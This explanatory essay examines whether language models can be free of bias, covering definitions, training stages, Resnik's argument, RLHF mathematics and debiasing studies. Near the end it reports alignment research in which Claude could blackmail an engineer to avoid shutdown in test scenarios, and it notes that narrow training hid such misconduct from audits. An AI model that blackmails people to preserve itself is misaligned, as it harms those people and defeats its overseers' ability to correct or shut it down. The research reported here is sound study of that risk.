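# Whether a language model can be free of bias, and what a realistic standard of reduced bias would be

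## What "bias" means and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from an enormous collection of text and uses them to produce new text, a small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people consult them about facts, work, health and, increasingly, politics. Researchers have found many cases in which the output favours some people or opinions over others. Whether a developer could ever remove such tendencies completely depends on what "bias" means. In one sense of the word this is impossible, and that is not a problem, but in other senses the answer is disputed.

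Specialists are often no clearer than everyone else about what "bias" means. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of the term beyond a mathematical one. They had excluded papers on purely technical biases, such as a model's sensitivity to word order, so the figure describes work on people and opinions, where one would most want a definition.

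### Four senses in one request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with an opinion piece about a plan to extend public health insurance to more adults.

The exact wording of the request probably never appeared in the model's training text. The model still produces several paragraphs of argument because its design and training lead it to handle a new request like similar old ones. The assumptions that let a learner go beyond its examples in this way are called *inductive bias*, and they need not have anything to do with patients or parties.

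Now the writer asks what the plan would cost. To a statistician, a method of estimation has a bias when its average result differs from the true value:

bias = (average estimate) − (true value).

If the true cost is 10 billion dollars a year and the model answers 9 once and 11 another time, its answers are noisy but unbiased. Answers of 7, 8 and 9 average 8, so they have a bias of −2 billion. This kind of bias is *statistical error in one direction*, and more data of the same kind will not average it away.

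*Group disparity* is a difference in how a model treats or describes people according to race, sex, religion or a similar attribute. Two writers might send the same request, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and the second might get a thinner draft. Or the draft might describe people on public insurance through a stereotype. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, express equal treatment as a condition on some measured outcome M. For any two groups G and G′,

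|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε.

Whoever applies the formula chooses M, which could be the accuracy of the answers or the rate of some error, and ε, the largest gap they will tolerate.

*Political slant*, finally, is a tendency to favour one side of a political dispute through content, emphasis, tone or refusal. A single draft rarely reveals it, because a piece requested in support of a plan should favour that plan. The slant becomes visible when the model is also asked for the opposite piece. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes its own test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test uses such pairs of requests, including one on Democratic and Republican health care policies. A model gets a low score if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other.

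A model can have any of these without the rest. It may estimate costs accurately and serve every kind of writer equally well, yet reliably write better prose for one party. Sometimes one bias contributes to another. A model that underestimates the cost of every plan makes expensive plans look better than they are, and if one party proposes more of those, the error favors that party.

### Describing a tendency and judging it

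Ghosh and Wilson trace the word "bias" to an Old French term for a slant, which reached English through the game of bowls, where a ball's uneven weight makes it curve. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, return to this older, more neutral usage and define bias as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard but not by another. In the American figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the population as a whole, but the percentages alone don't show whether either deviation is unjust. That also depends on what the distribution of jobs ought to be and how people come to enter each profession.

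Danks and London also describe a case in which statistical and moral standards conflict. A developer is building a system to help allocate health care, but the existing pattern of care is unfair. To avoid a moral bias, the developer might train the system on data that reflect the desired pattern instead, deliberately introducing a statistical bias relative to the world as it is.

Reporting a tendency is different from calling it harmful. Suppose a chatbot adds caveats to 60% of its essays for one party's health plan and to 30% of its essays for the other's. Anyone can check that description by counting. Condemning the gap requires a norm, such as that a general assistant should serve supporters of both parties equally well. Someone who thinks caveats should follow the evidence could approve of the same gap if the first plan rests on weaker studies. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the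 general point that a judgment of bias presupposes a normative baseline.

Philosophers disagree about whether the neutral usage should count as bias at all. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thomas Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias" from an innocuous one, as in "a biased coin", and treats both as systematic departure from a norm or standard. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, objects to positing the innocuous sense. The dispute matters little for language models as long as speakers keep the two uses apart. If Berker is right, the claim that all learning involves bias describes only learning, not bias.

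*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) makes the more radical proposal of giving up the word "bias". It argues that bias is always relative to a standard, usually left unstated, and that open-ended writing has no such standard because there is no decision to audit and no alternative output to compare. It proposes asking instead what position a model's text comes from, who answers for that position and how others can contest it. The paper is right that bias is relative to a standard, but its claim about comparison seems too strong, because a tester can produce an alternative output by asking the model for the opposing essay. Comparing the two essays still doesn't explain why they ought to match, and that reason has to come from a stated norm.

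### How developers train a model, and where they choose

A model picks up tendencies at several stages, and people make decisions at each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual order of these stages.

Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from the internet. They then delete duplicates, filter out harmful material and try to improve the coverage of topics and sources. Each filter reflects a judgment about which writing is worth learning from. Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023), in *Biases in Large Language Models*, note that companies favour sources with a reputation for quality, such as Wikipedia, and discard others, such as YouTube comments. But they also cite Wikipedia's own figures, which show that 87% of its editors are male and more than half give English as their primary language. They argue that even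 a model trained on the entire Web would show biased behaviour.

Next comes *pretraining*. The program receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that the piece that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of

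−log p(next piece | everything before it)

over the whole collection. Nothing in this quantity distinguishes a true sentence from a false one, or a fair description from a slur; it rewards only good prediction. After weeks or months the developer has a *base model*, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions poorly. Given the opening of an article on public insurance, it will tend to go on as such articles go on in its training text.

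*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples, such as requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. The result can depend on what a rater considers a balanced paragraph on health care, and on the company's guidelines for raters. Some companies also write down the character they want the model to have. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for answers that fit a list of traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal. That trait reflects Anthropic's judgment about what good political conversation looks like, and another company could decide differently.

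The *system prompt* comes last. It is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a company can rewrite it quickly. Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to ask for balanced information on political questions and for neutral terms rather than loaded ones. The company says this method is not foolproof but can make a substantial difference. A business that builds its own product on the model can write different instructions that reflect its own values.

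Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, so the choice of tests determines which faults they find in time to correct. Gallegos and colleagues warn that a test set that doesn't represent the eventual users well can steer development towards the people it does represent.

Researchers can measure some of what goes into a language model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three open models and used other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The results below are for Olmo 3, the only one of the three whose post-training data they could also examine.

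| Stage of training | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining text | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Later, more selective pretraining text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Examples for supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 to 1 |
| Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 to 1 |

Most of the text has no evident leaning. The post-training data contain less political text than the pretraining data, but that text leans more to one side. Ceron and colleagues compared the positions in the training text with the positions in the models' answers on eight policy issues, including social welfare and migration, and found an average correlation of 0.88. Most of the base models already leaned the same way as their data before human raters had seen any answers.

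This is good evidence that the slant does not begin with post-training, but weaker evidence about its causes. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues say that it does not establish that changing the data would shift the model proportionally. The labelling also missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than the table suggests. Ceron and colleagues call what they found "stances" because people often take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting. Measuring a two-to-one ratio in the world's text does not determine whether it needs correcting.

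### Three versions of the impossibility claim

People who say that no language model can be free of bias may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The *tendency claim* is that every model has some tendency that its data alone do not determine. It concerns inductive bias, not harm.

The *harm claim* is that every model has some harmful bias, meaning a tendency that a stated norm condemns. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that this is true of models as developers now build them because they learn from human text. Testing the claim requires choosing a norm first. The claim is very hard to deny if the norm forbids any measurable difference between any two groups, but it might be false for a particular model if the norm forbids only large differences in a few important decisions.

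The *agreement claim* is that no model can satisfy everyone's definition of "unbiased". Gallegos and colleagues conclude that there is no universal specification of fairness, because the people a system affects have different requirements for the same use of it, and some measures of fairness between groups conflict. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition, and says that fewer models will pass a test of even-handedness as it includes more dimensions. Taken literally, the agreement claim is trivial, because one partisan who counts every concession to the other side as bias is enough to make it true. The claim is more interesting when limited to definitions that reasonable people hold, but even then it doesn't rule out a model that fully meets any one of them.

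Of the three, only the tendency claim has a short proof. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave it in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), where "bias" means any reason to prefer one generalisation to another besides how well it fits the examples seen so far.

Suppose a learner must sort requests about health care into requests for an argument and requests for a neutral explanation. It uses three yes-or-no features: whether the request mentions a party, whether it contains the word "persuade", and whether it names an audience. That makes 2³ = 8 kinds of request. A rule assigns one of the two answers to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the learner is shown the correct answers for five of the eight kinds, 2³ = 8 rules fit all five, one for each way of filling in the three unseen kinds. For any unseen kind, four of these rules give "argument" and four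 give "explanation".

A sixth example cuts the surviving rules to four, which still split two against two on each of the remaining two kinds. In general, if there are N possible cases and the learner has seen n of them, 2^(N−n) rules survive, and half of them give each answer for any unseen case. A learner with no preference among the rules that fit its examples can therefore only repeat what it has seen.

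To get further, the learner must prefer some rules to others. If it favours rules that depend on a single feature, and the word "persuade" accounts for all five examples, it can classify the other three kinds, though it may be wrong about them. This preference did not come from the examples, but without one the learner could not give an answer. A learner could use earlier tasks to find out which preferences work well, but only by assuming that the next task will resemble them, which is also an inductive bias.

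Language models are almost always in this position, because there are vastly more possible requests than any collection of text could cover. The tendency claim is therefore true of them, but harmless, because a preference for simple rules favours no party or social group. A developer who answers a complaint about political slant by saying that all learning requires bias has not addressed the complaint. A learner that treats new cases like old ones will tend to carry forward whatever regularities the old cases contain, including the unjust ones. Whether further training could remove those while keeping the rest matters for the harm claim, but Mitchell's argument cannot settle it by counting rules.

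## The argument that training on human text makes bias unavoidable

Mitchell's proof shows that a learner needs assumptions, but it leaves open whether a language model has to pick up unjust regularities along with the useful ones. The linguist Philip Resnik argues that it does. Resnik published the final version of the argument in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2025, as a position paper meant to start a debate. It has four premises:

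1. Developers build a language model to match the distribution of human text, meaning how often people write one thing rather than another.
2. Human text reflects harmful attitudes as well as grammar and facts.
3. Distribution alone cannot separate the meaning of a word from harmless regularities in its use, or harmless regularities from objectionable ones.
4. Later training cannot repair this, because it has to preserve most of what the model learned from the text.

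If all four premises hold, every language model of the present design has harmful biases. Resnik limits this conclusion to the present design. He does not think that every system that learns from human language must repeat society's prejudices, and he suggests designs that would separate a word's stable meaning from the other things people associate with it.

### Two formulas for bias

Resnik's formulas use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q:

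D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(o) log [P(o) / Q(o)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs o. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The same measure defines the quality of a language model, since a perfect one would have zero divergence from human text.

Resnik treats anything that can be biased as a function f, with internal structure X, that turns an input a into an output o. The formula for bias in general is

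B = D( P_f(o | a; X) ‖ P_f(o; X) )⁻¹.

It compares the probability of each output given this input with its probability before f receives any input. For example, a program might read job applications and invite half of all applicants to an interview. If one application raises the chance of an invitation from 50% to 90%, the divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms) and B is 1/0.37, or 2.7. If the same application raises the chance only to 60%, the divergence is 0.02 and B is about 50. A program that ignores applications has a divergence of zero and therefore infinite bias.

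On this formula nothing is ever free of bias, because 1/D stays above zero for any finite D. Resnik does not regard that as a criticism of anything. Bias in this sense is a value-free predisposition, close to the inductive bias that all learning needs, so the argument requires another formula for the harmful kind:

B_h = D( P_full ‖ P_allowed )⁻¹.

P_full is shorthand for the probability of each output when the function uses everything in its internal representation of the input. P_allowed is shorthand for those probabilities when the representation contains no information that a norm forbids the function from using, such as the applicant's sex.

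The inverse in this formula seems to be a mistake. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of an invitation when the program has no information about sex. If that information raises the chance to 60%, B_h is about 50. If it raises the chance to 90%, B_h falls to 2.7, so the program that discriminates more gets the better score. A program that ignores sex gets an infinite bias score. The inverse appears in both Resnik's preprint and the journal version, and was probably carried over from the general formula, where it makes sense.

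The plain divergence, without the inverse, puts these cases in the right order and is zero for the program that ignores sex. Resnik calls the formulas provisional and does not rest the argument on them, but the zero means that harmful bias is not unavoidable by definition, so the argument depends on its premises. Reaching zero may still be very hard. Someone must decide which information is off limits, and a first name or a women's football team on a CV reveals an applicant's sex even if the form never asks for it.

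### What a model can learn from text alone

Few researchers would dispute that pretraining rewards a model for closely matching human text, or that people's prejudices show in what they write. Resnik argues that those prejudices are hard to filter out because a model can connect two words that rarely appear together if both appear near a third. For example, writers seldom mention *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae together, but they describe both the Paris insurgents and the Spartans as "outnumbered". Longer chains of shared words produce more remote connections. Deleting every sentence that calls a nurse "she" might therefore leave the association between nurses and women largely intact.

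The central premise is that training on human text treats all regularities alike. Resnik illustrates this with three facts about nurses in the United States. Nurses work in healthcare, which is part of what the word means. They are likely to wear blue at work, which could have been otherwise but is harmless to rely on. They are also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but it is objectionable for a party guest to take a woman in a dress for a nurse more readily than a man in a suit. In the training text, "nurse" often appears near "hospital" and near "she". Pretraining rewards a model for predicting both and contains no signal that only the first comes from the meaning of the word.

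This describes the training objective correctly, but it doesn't follow that the trained model lacks the distinction. People also write about norms when they complain about being taken for a nurse, publish guides to fair hiring or argue over stereotypes in novels. To predict such passages well, a model must internally distinguish assumptions that offend people from those that don't. Resnik accepts that the paper doesn't prove that pretrained models fail to encode the distinction, but argues that anyone who thinks they do encode it should supply evidence. Resnik adds that a model's answers to direct questions are not enough, because experiments with dialects have found models to be prejudiced against a group they describe in flattering terms.

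Kotek and Dockum (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, gave four models sentences in which a pronoun could refer to people in either of two occupations. The models were three to six times more likely to choose the occupation that matched the stereotype for the pronoun's gender. They overlooked the ambiguity 95% of the time, but recognised it when the prompt raised it explicitly.

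A model can also contain a regularity without using it. Resnik's premise concerns what a model's representations contain, while the harmful-bias formula measures whether forbidden information changes the output. The guest at the party is wrong to make the assumption about a stranger, but not to know that most nurses are women. A useful model needs the same knowledge, for example to answer a question about the workforce or recognise a stereotype in someone's draft. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, make the point with a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should be aware of but should not assert in half of its answers. The question is then whether later training can stop a model from using a regularity it has learned.

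### What later training can change

Resnik gives several reasons for doubt, mostly about reinforcement learning from human feedback. The judgments come from a small group of people who follow a developer's instructions, so training replaces the biases of many writers with those of a few raters. Norms also change. In the 1930s people looked down on those who wore glasses, which is hard to imagine now. The last reason, which can be checked mathematically, is that the training procedure penalizes moving too far from the earlier model.

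The standard procedure looks for the model π that maximises

(average reward) − β · D(π ‖ π_ref).

The reward is a score that predicts which answers human raters would prefer. The reference model π_ref is the model at the start of this stage, usually after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answer that the reward scores accurately, and stops it from giving one high-scoring answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most practical methods as including this penalty.

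For any given prompt, the best possible solution multiplies the old probability of each answer y by a factor that depends on its reward r(y):

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the objective, for any candidate model π, into

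β log Z − β · D(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every candidate. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Comparing two answers removes Z:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose a model has to continue a sentence about a nurse whose sex is unknown, and it is nine times as likely to write "she" as "he" (an invented figure). The developer gives "he" a higher reward than "she".

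| Reward advantage of "he" | Odds of "she" to "he" | Share of "she" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 × β | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| 2 × β | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 2.2 × β (that is, ln 9 × β) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 × β | 0.4 to 1 | 31% |

The penalty weakens the correction, but a large enough reward removes the bias, and an even larger one reverses it. If a developer knows about a bias on a particular prompt and what the odds should be, there is a reward that produces exactly those odds.

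The correction also need not damage the rest of what the model has learned. Dymetman also proves that, of all the distributions that meet a chosen target, the one with this form diverges least from the original. With a target of 50% "she", the correction multiplies the probability of every continuation that contains "she" by 5/9 and of every continuation that contains "he" by 5. The relative odds within each group stay the same. If a continuation in which she goes to lunch was twice as likely as one in which she goes home, it still is. Resnik describes a trade-off between pushing a model away from harmful structure and keeping the useful structure that took so much effort to acquire, but that trade-off can be mild for one well-specified bias.

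Real training only approximates this optimum. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change made for prompts about nurses also affects prompts about engineers, prompts in other languages and requests nobody had in mind. This spread is often the purpose of training, but it can also go wrong. In an experiment Resnik cites, training a model on malicious computer code led it to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

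### When the raters do not object

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the best formal support for Resnik's last premise in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that the penalty passes on the reference model's bias even when the reward represents human preferences perfectly. In the nurse example, if raters like both versions of the sentence equally, the rewards are equal and the multiplying factor is one. The odds therefore stay at 9 to 1, and the model still produces "she" nine times out of ten.

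How strongly would they have to prefer "he" to even the odds? In the usual model of preferences, the share of raters who choose one answer over another is

exp(reward gap) / (1 + exp(reward gap)).

If β is 1, the necessary gap is ln 9, and 90% of the raters would have to prefer "he". If β is 0.1, the gap is 0.22, and about 55% is enough. Xiao and colleagues tested both values. Whether a bias that most raters would barely notice survives can therefore depend on a number that the developer chose for other reasons. It also matters whether the developer asked the raters to look for the bias, since raters who judge one answer at a time cannot see that nine in ten say "she".

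Xiao and colleagues also describe an extreme case they call preference collapse. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of zero, no reward can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. Language models normally give every continuation at least some probability, so the practical concern is answers so rare that they almost never come up in training to be rewarded. In tests on two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers and found that the reference model very often gave one answer in the pair nearly all the probability.

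That result is weaker evidence about minority opinions than it may seem. The probability of an answer shrinks with each added word, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of the imbalance. Two answers that express the same opinion at different lengths could differ just as much in probability.

They also tried to remove the problem at its source by replacing the penalty with a reward for variety. In its pure form, this wrecked the smaller model. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was 2,344, compared with 7 under standard training. This bears out Resnik's warning that a model needs something to keep it close to natural language. A modified method, which relies on the reference model mainly to recognise unnatural answers, reduced the mismatch with the raters' preferences by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. So a language model does not need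 the usual penalty, although the alternative still left a good deal of mismatch. Even a perfect match would remove only the bias that comes from the reference model, and it would reproduce any prejudice the raters have.

### Knowing every case and the right target

The pronoun example relied on the assumptions that the developer knew about the imbalance and that even odds were the right correction. In practice, it is hard for developers to identify imbalances and to determine the right correction.

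Even odds are one of several plausible targets. Someone who wants fiction to avoid stereotypes might choose them, while someone simulating a hospital's workforce might want the proportions in official job statistics. If an earlier sentence calls the nurse Mr Smith, the right share of "she" is close to zero. Kotek and Dockum found that the models' choices were closer to people's beliefs about occupations than to official statistics, and that they exaggerated even those beliefs. Moving such a model towards the statistics would reduce its stereotyping but would not meet a standard of equal treatment in every sentence. The mathematics works equally well for any of these targets, so it gives no reason to choose one over another.

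Reward models can also be biased. MIT News (2024) reported in *Study: Some Language Reward Models Exhibit Political Bias* that reward models meant to favour truthful answers leaned clearly to the left across several common datasets. A developer who uses such a reward model in training may add a political slant while trying to improve accuracy.

Resnik says that harmful human biases are too numerous to catalogue and keep changing, and compares trying to remove them to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. Even excellent methods might not remove every bias. If a model starts with 1,000 separate biases and a developer has a 99.9% chance of removing each one, independently of the others, the chance that none remains is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 5,000 biases, it is below 1%. Real corrections are not independent, because a model that learns not to assume a nurse's sex may apply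 the lesson to secretaries and pilots. That could make complete success more likely than in this calculation, but the developer's methods could also miss a whole group of related biases.

### The same claim about politics

A similar claim about political slant arose separately. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) concluded in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* that no language model can be entirely free of social biases, and journalists and other researchers have often repeated this.

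Feng and colleagues began by giving 14 models, from BERT to GPT-4, the 62 statements of the political compass test, a popular questionnaire that scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic scale and a social one. Some of the older models only fill in missing words, so the researchers compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". The other models wrote responses, which a separate program classified by whether they agreed with the statement. The models' scores fell in all four quarters of the compass. On average, they were 2.97 points from the centre on the social scale and 0.87 on the economic one.

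Feng and colleagues then continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material, each from news outlets and from Reddit. They first filtered out text that seemed hateful. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. This is stronger evidence of cause than the correlations that Ceron and colleagues found, because the researchers altered the data themselves. The largest reported shift took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were small, however, and more text and longer training did not push the model to the extremes.

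Finally, they trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The versions had similar overall accuracy, but their errors affected different groups. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people and 85.6 on hate speech against men; the version trained on right-leaning news scored 88.8 and 86.9. On misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets, and the right-leaning versions were stricter with left-leaning ones. On one hate-speech test, combining the models gave an overall accuracy of 90.2, compared with 88.8 for the best single model, though higher overall accuracy does not necessarily mean smaller gaps between groups.

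None of this proves that bias is unavoidable. Feng, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) give the reason for the general claim most clearly in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They argue that developers cannot filter political opinions out of the training text, because that would amount to censorship and would exclude people from political participation, and that unfair models inevitably follow if the opinions stay in. But the objection to filtering is moral, not technical. The experiments changed only the text and did not test whether post-training could correct the slant, so they don't show that keeping the opinions makes unfairness inevitable.

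The RoBERTa result suggests the opposite. If training on one collection of posts can move a model's score from one side of zero to the other, some milder mixture would presumably leave it near zero. A score near zero would not make the model neutral, because the score adds up answers on many issues, and extreme views in opposite directions can cancel out. Feng and colleagues also note that critics find the test vaguely worded, unclear in its scoring and tilted towards libertarian answers, and that it concentrates on Western disputes.

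MIT Technology Review's *AI language models are rife with political biases* brought the claim to a wider public in August 2023. Chan Park, one of the researchers, told the magazine that no language model can be entirely free from political biases. This was a researcher's judgment based on the experiments and the dilemma about filtering, though it sounds like a proven limit of the technology when quoted alone.

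Later writers have reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Thierry Poibeau (2024) argues that completely unbiased models are unattainable because there is no universal ground truth to compare them with. Humphreys (2025), in *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, calls ideology-free AI a fantasy and points to an American executive order that demanded unbiased AI while treating diversity initiatives as an example of biased ideology. Both arguments concern whether people can agree on what counts as unbiased. They would apply equally to a model that had never learned from human text, so they cannot support Resnik's explanation of where bias comes from.

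Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in newer models' answers. But many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which is evidence against the idea that training text permanently fixes a model's politics.

### How far the argument reaches

Resnik's argument is strong for base models. A model trained only to predict a broad sample of human text will almost certainly repeat some stereotypes, which violates nearly any norm against stereotyping.

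The argument is weaker for a model that has been through post-training. The pronoun calculation shows that a developer can cancel a known bias, so the premise that later training cannot repair the damage is false if it means that every bias must remain. The premise is much more plausible if it means that a developer cannot be sure the repair is complete, since no current method guarantees that the developer has found every harmful bias and corrected each by the right amount. The harm claim therefore almost certainly holds under the strictest norms. Under a norm limited to large differences in specified decisions, only testing a particular model could settle whether the claim holds.

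Resnik would object that tests miss biases that don't show in a model's outputs, and that confidence in a model, as in a new drug, should also rest on understanding how it works. That is a good reason to distrust a narrow test that finds no bias. Known biases are still worth correcting, though, because later training works best on a bias that has been identified and has an agreed target.

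## How far bias can be reduced, and what remains

If Resnik's balloon comparison is right, reducing one bias should increase another. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested this in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*. They tried to reduce one bias at a time, concerning gender, race, religion or profession, and measured all four after each attempt. They used four methods on ten small open models, with between 1 and 7 billion weights, for a total of 160 attempts and 640 measurements.

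The measurements came from StereoSet, a widely used set of test items. One item begins "My neighbor is Hispanic" and offers three continuations: a stereotype (he doesn't speak English), its opposite (he went to college and is a teacher) and an irrelevant remark about dogs. The *stereotype score*, S, is the percentage of items for which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite, so the ideal is 50. The *coherence score* is the percentage for which at least one of the two sensible continuations gets a higher probability than the irrelevant one. Chand and colleagues mainly report a combination of the two:

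combined score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the attempts. The combined scores for the other three biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of the measurements. Some of these declines may reflect lost coherence rather than stronger bias, because the combined score depends on both. If the stereotype score stays at 60 while coherence drops from 90 to 80, the combined score drops from 72 to 64. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more of it. But when Chand and colleagues looked at stereotype scores alone, they still found many attempts that lowered the targeted bias and raised others.

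Most of the methods worked poorly even on their targets. BiasEdit, which changes some of the model's weights, lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of attempts. An instruction to avoid the stereotype lowered it in 45%, and two methods that edit the model's internal activity lowered it in 42.5% and 35%. A random disturbance would lower the score about half the time. The experiment is good evidence that a poorly working correction can do damage elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what happens when a correction succeeds.

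### Balancing the data and training on preferred answers

The most direct remedy is to change the training data. A developer can add copies of sentences with the groups swapped, so that "nurse" appears near "he" as often as near "she". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* that repeating pretraining on such text is effective but very expensive. They tested a cheaper version, training an existing model further on sentences that contradict stereotypes.

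They compared it with several other methods, including their own, BiasUnlearn. BiasUnlearn trains the model to make stereotyped sentences less probable and their opposites more probable, while a penalty keeps its predictions on unrelated text close to the original. Whenever the score for one kind of bias falls below 50, the two sets of sentences change places, which stops the correction from going too far. These are the stereotype scores for Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights:

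| Method | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | Change in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.7 | – |
| Training on counter-stereotypes | 69.1 | 50.4 | 54.1 | 55.7 | +4.3 |
| Self-Debias (prompting) | 64.7 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 52.3 | −35.8 |
| BiasEdit | 44.7 | 40.3 | 50.5 | 52.0 | −26.1 |
| BiasUnlearn | 54.7 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 50.0 | −0.4 |

BiasUnlearn brought all four stereotype scores close to 50 with almost no loss of coherence. BiasEdit reversed two of the biases, so the model favoured the opposite of the stereotype. Chand and colleagues counted any fall in the stereotype score as a success, so their 72.5% for BiasEdit may include such reversals.

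Training on counter-stereotypes seems to have left most of the gender bias in place. But on CrowS-Pairs, a different collection of test sentences, the same method took Llama's gender score from 60.3 to 40.1, past the neutral score of 50 and into a bias in the opposite direction. A developer could therefore conclude that the correction was too weak or too strong, depending on the benchmark. BiasUnlearn again did better on CrowS-Pairs, with scores between 49.6 and 52.4 for gender, race and religion.

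Liu and colleagues also tried two standard forms of post-training on the same sentences. Supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of stereotypes and counter-stereotypes did not easily bring the score down to 50. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, kept lowering the score for as long as training continued, so it could end at 50 only if someone stopped it at the right moment. The formula for the optimal model also predicts that the score will fall past 50.

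All these scores come from short sentences much like those in the training data, so they don't measure whether a correction carries over to other situations. Some of the most careful recent work on that question concerns misconduct other than bias. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which Claude faced fictional dilemmas and could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour on these tests only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also included ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%.

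However, training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. They got better results by training Claude to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas. This produced the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did best on a broader assessment.

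A model's training before fine-tuning also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and, before fine-tuning them, trained them on documents that discuss a behaviour specification, a developer's statement of how its model should act. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the specification in those documents.

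Neither of these papers measured stereotypes. If their findings also hold for social bias, training a model on thousands of corrected sentences about nurses might reduce it less than training the model to explain why an employer should ignore an applicant's sex. In any case, a developer who trains on sentences like those in StereoSet can no longer use StereoSet to learn how the model behaves elsewhere.

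### Instructions that fail in realistic settings

A system prompt is easy to change, and earlier research had found that a simple warning against discrimination could nearly eliminate differences between groups. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) repeated such tests and then made them more like real hiring. A model had to decide whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed only in details that signalled race or sex. The study averaged results across four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

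In the simple version, the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White applicants rose from 2 percentage points to 11. With details from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models at the time, showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

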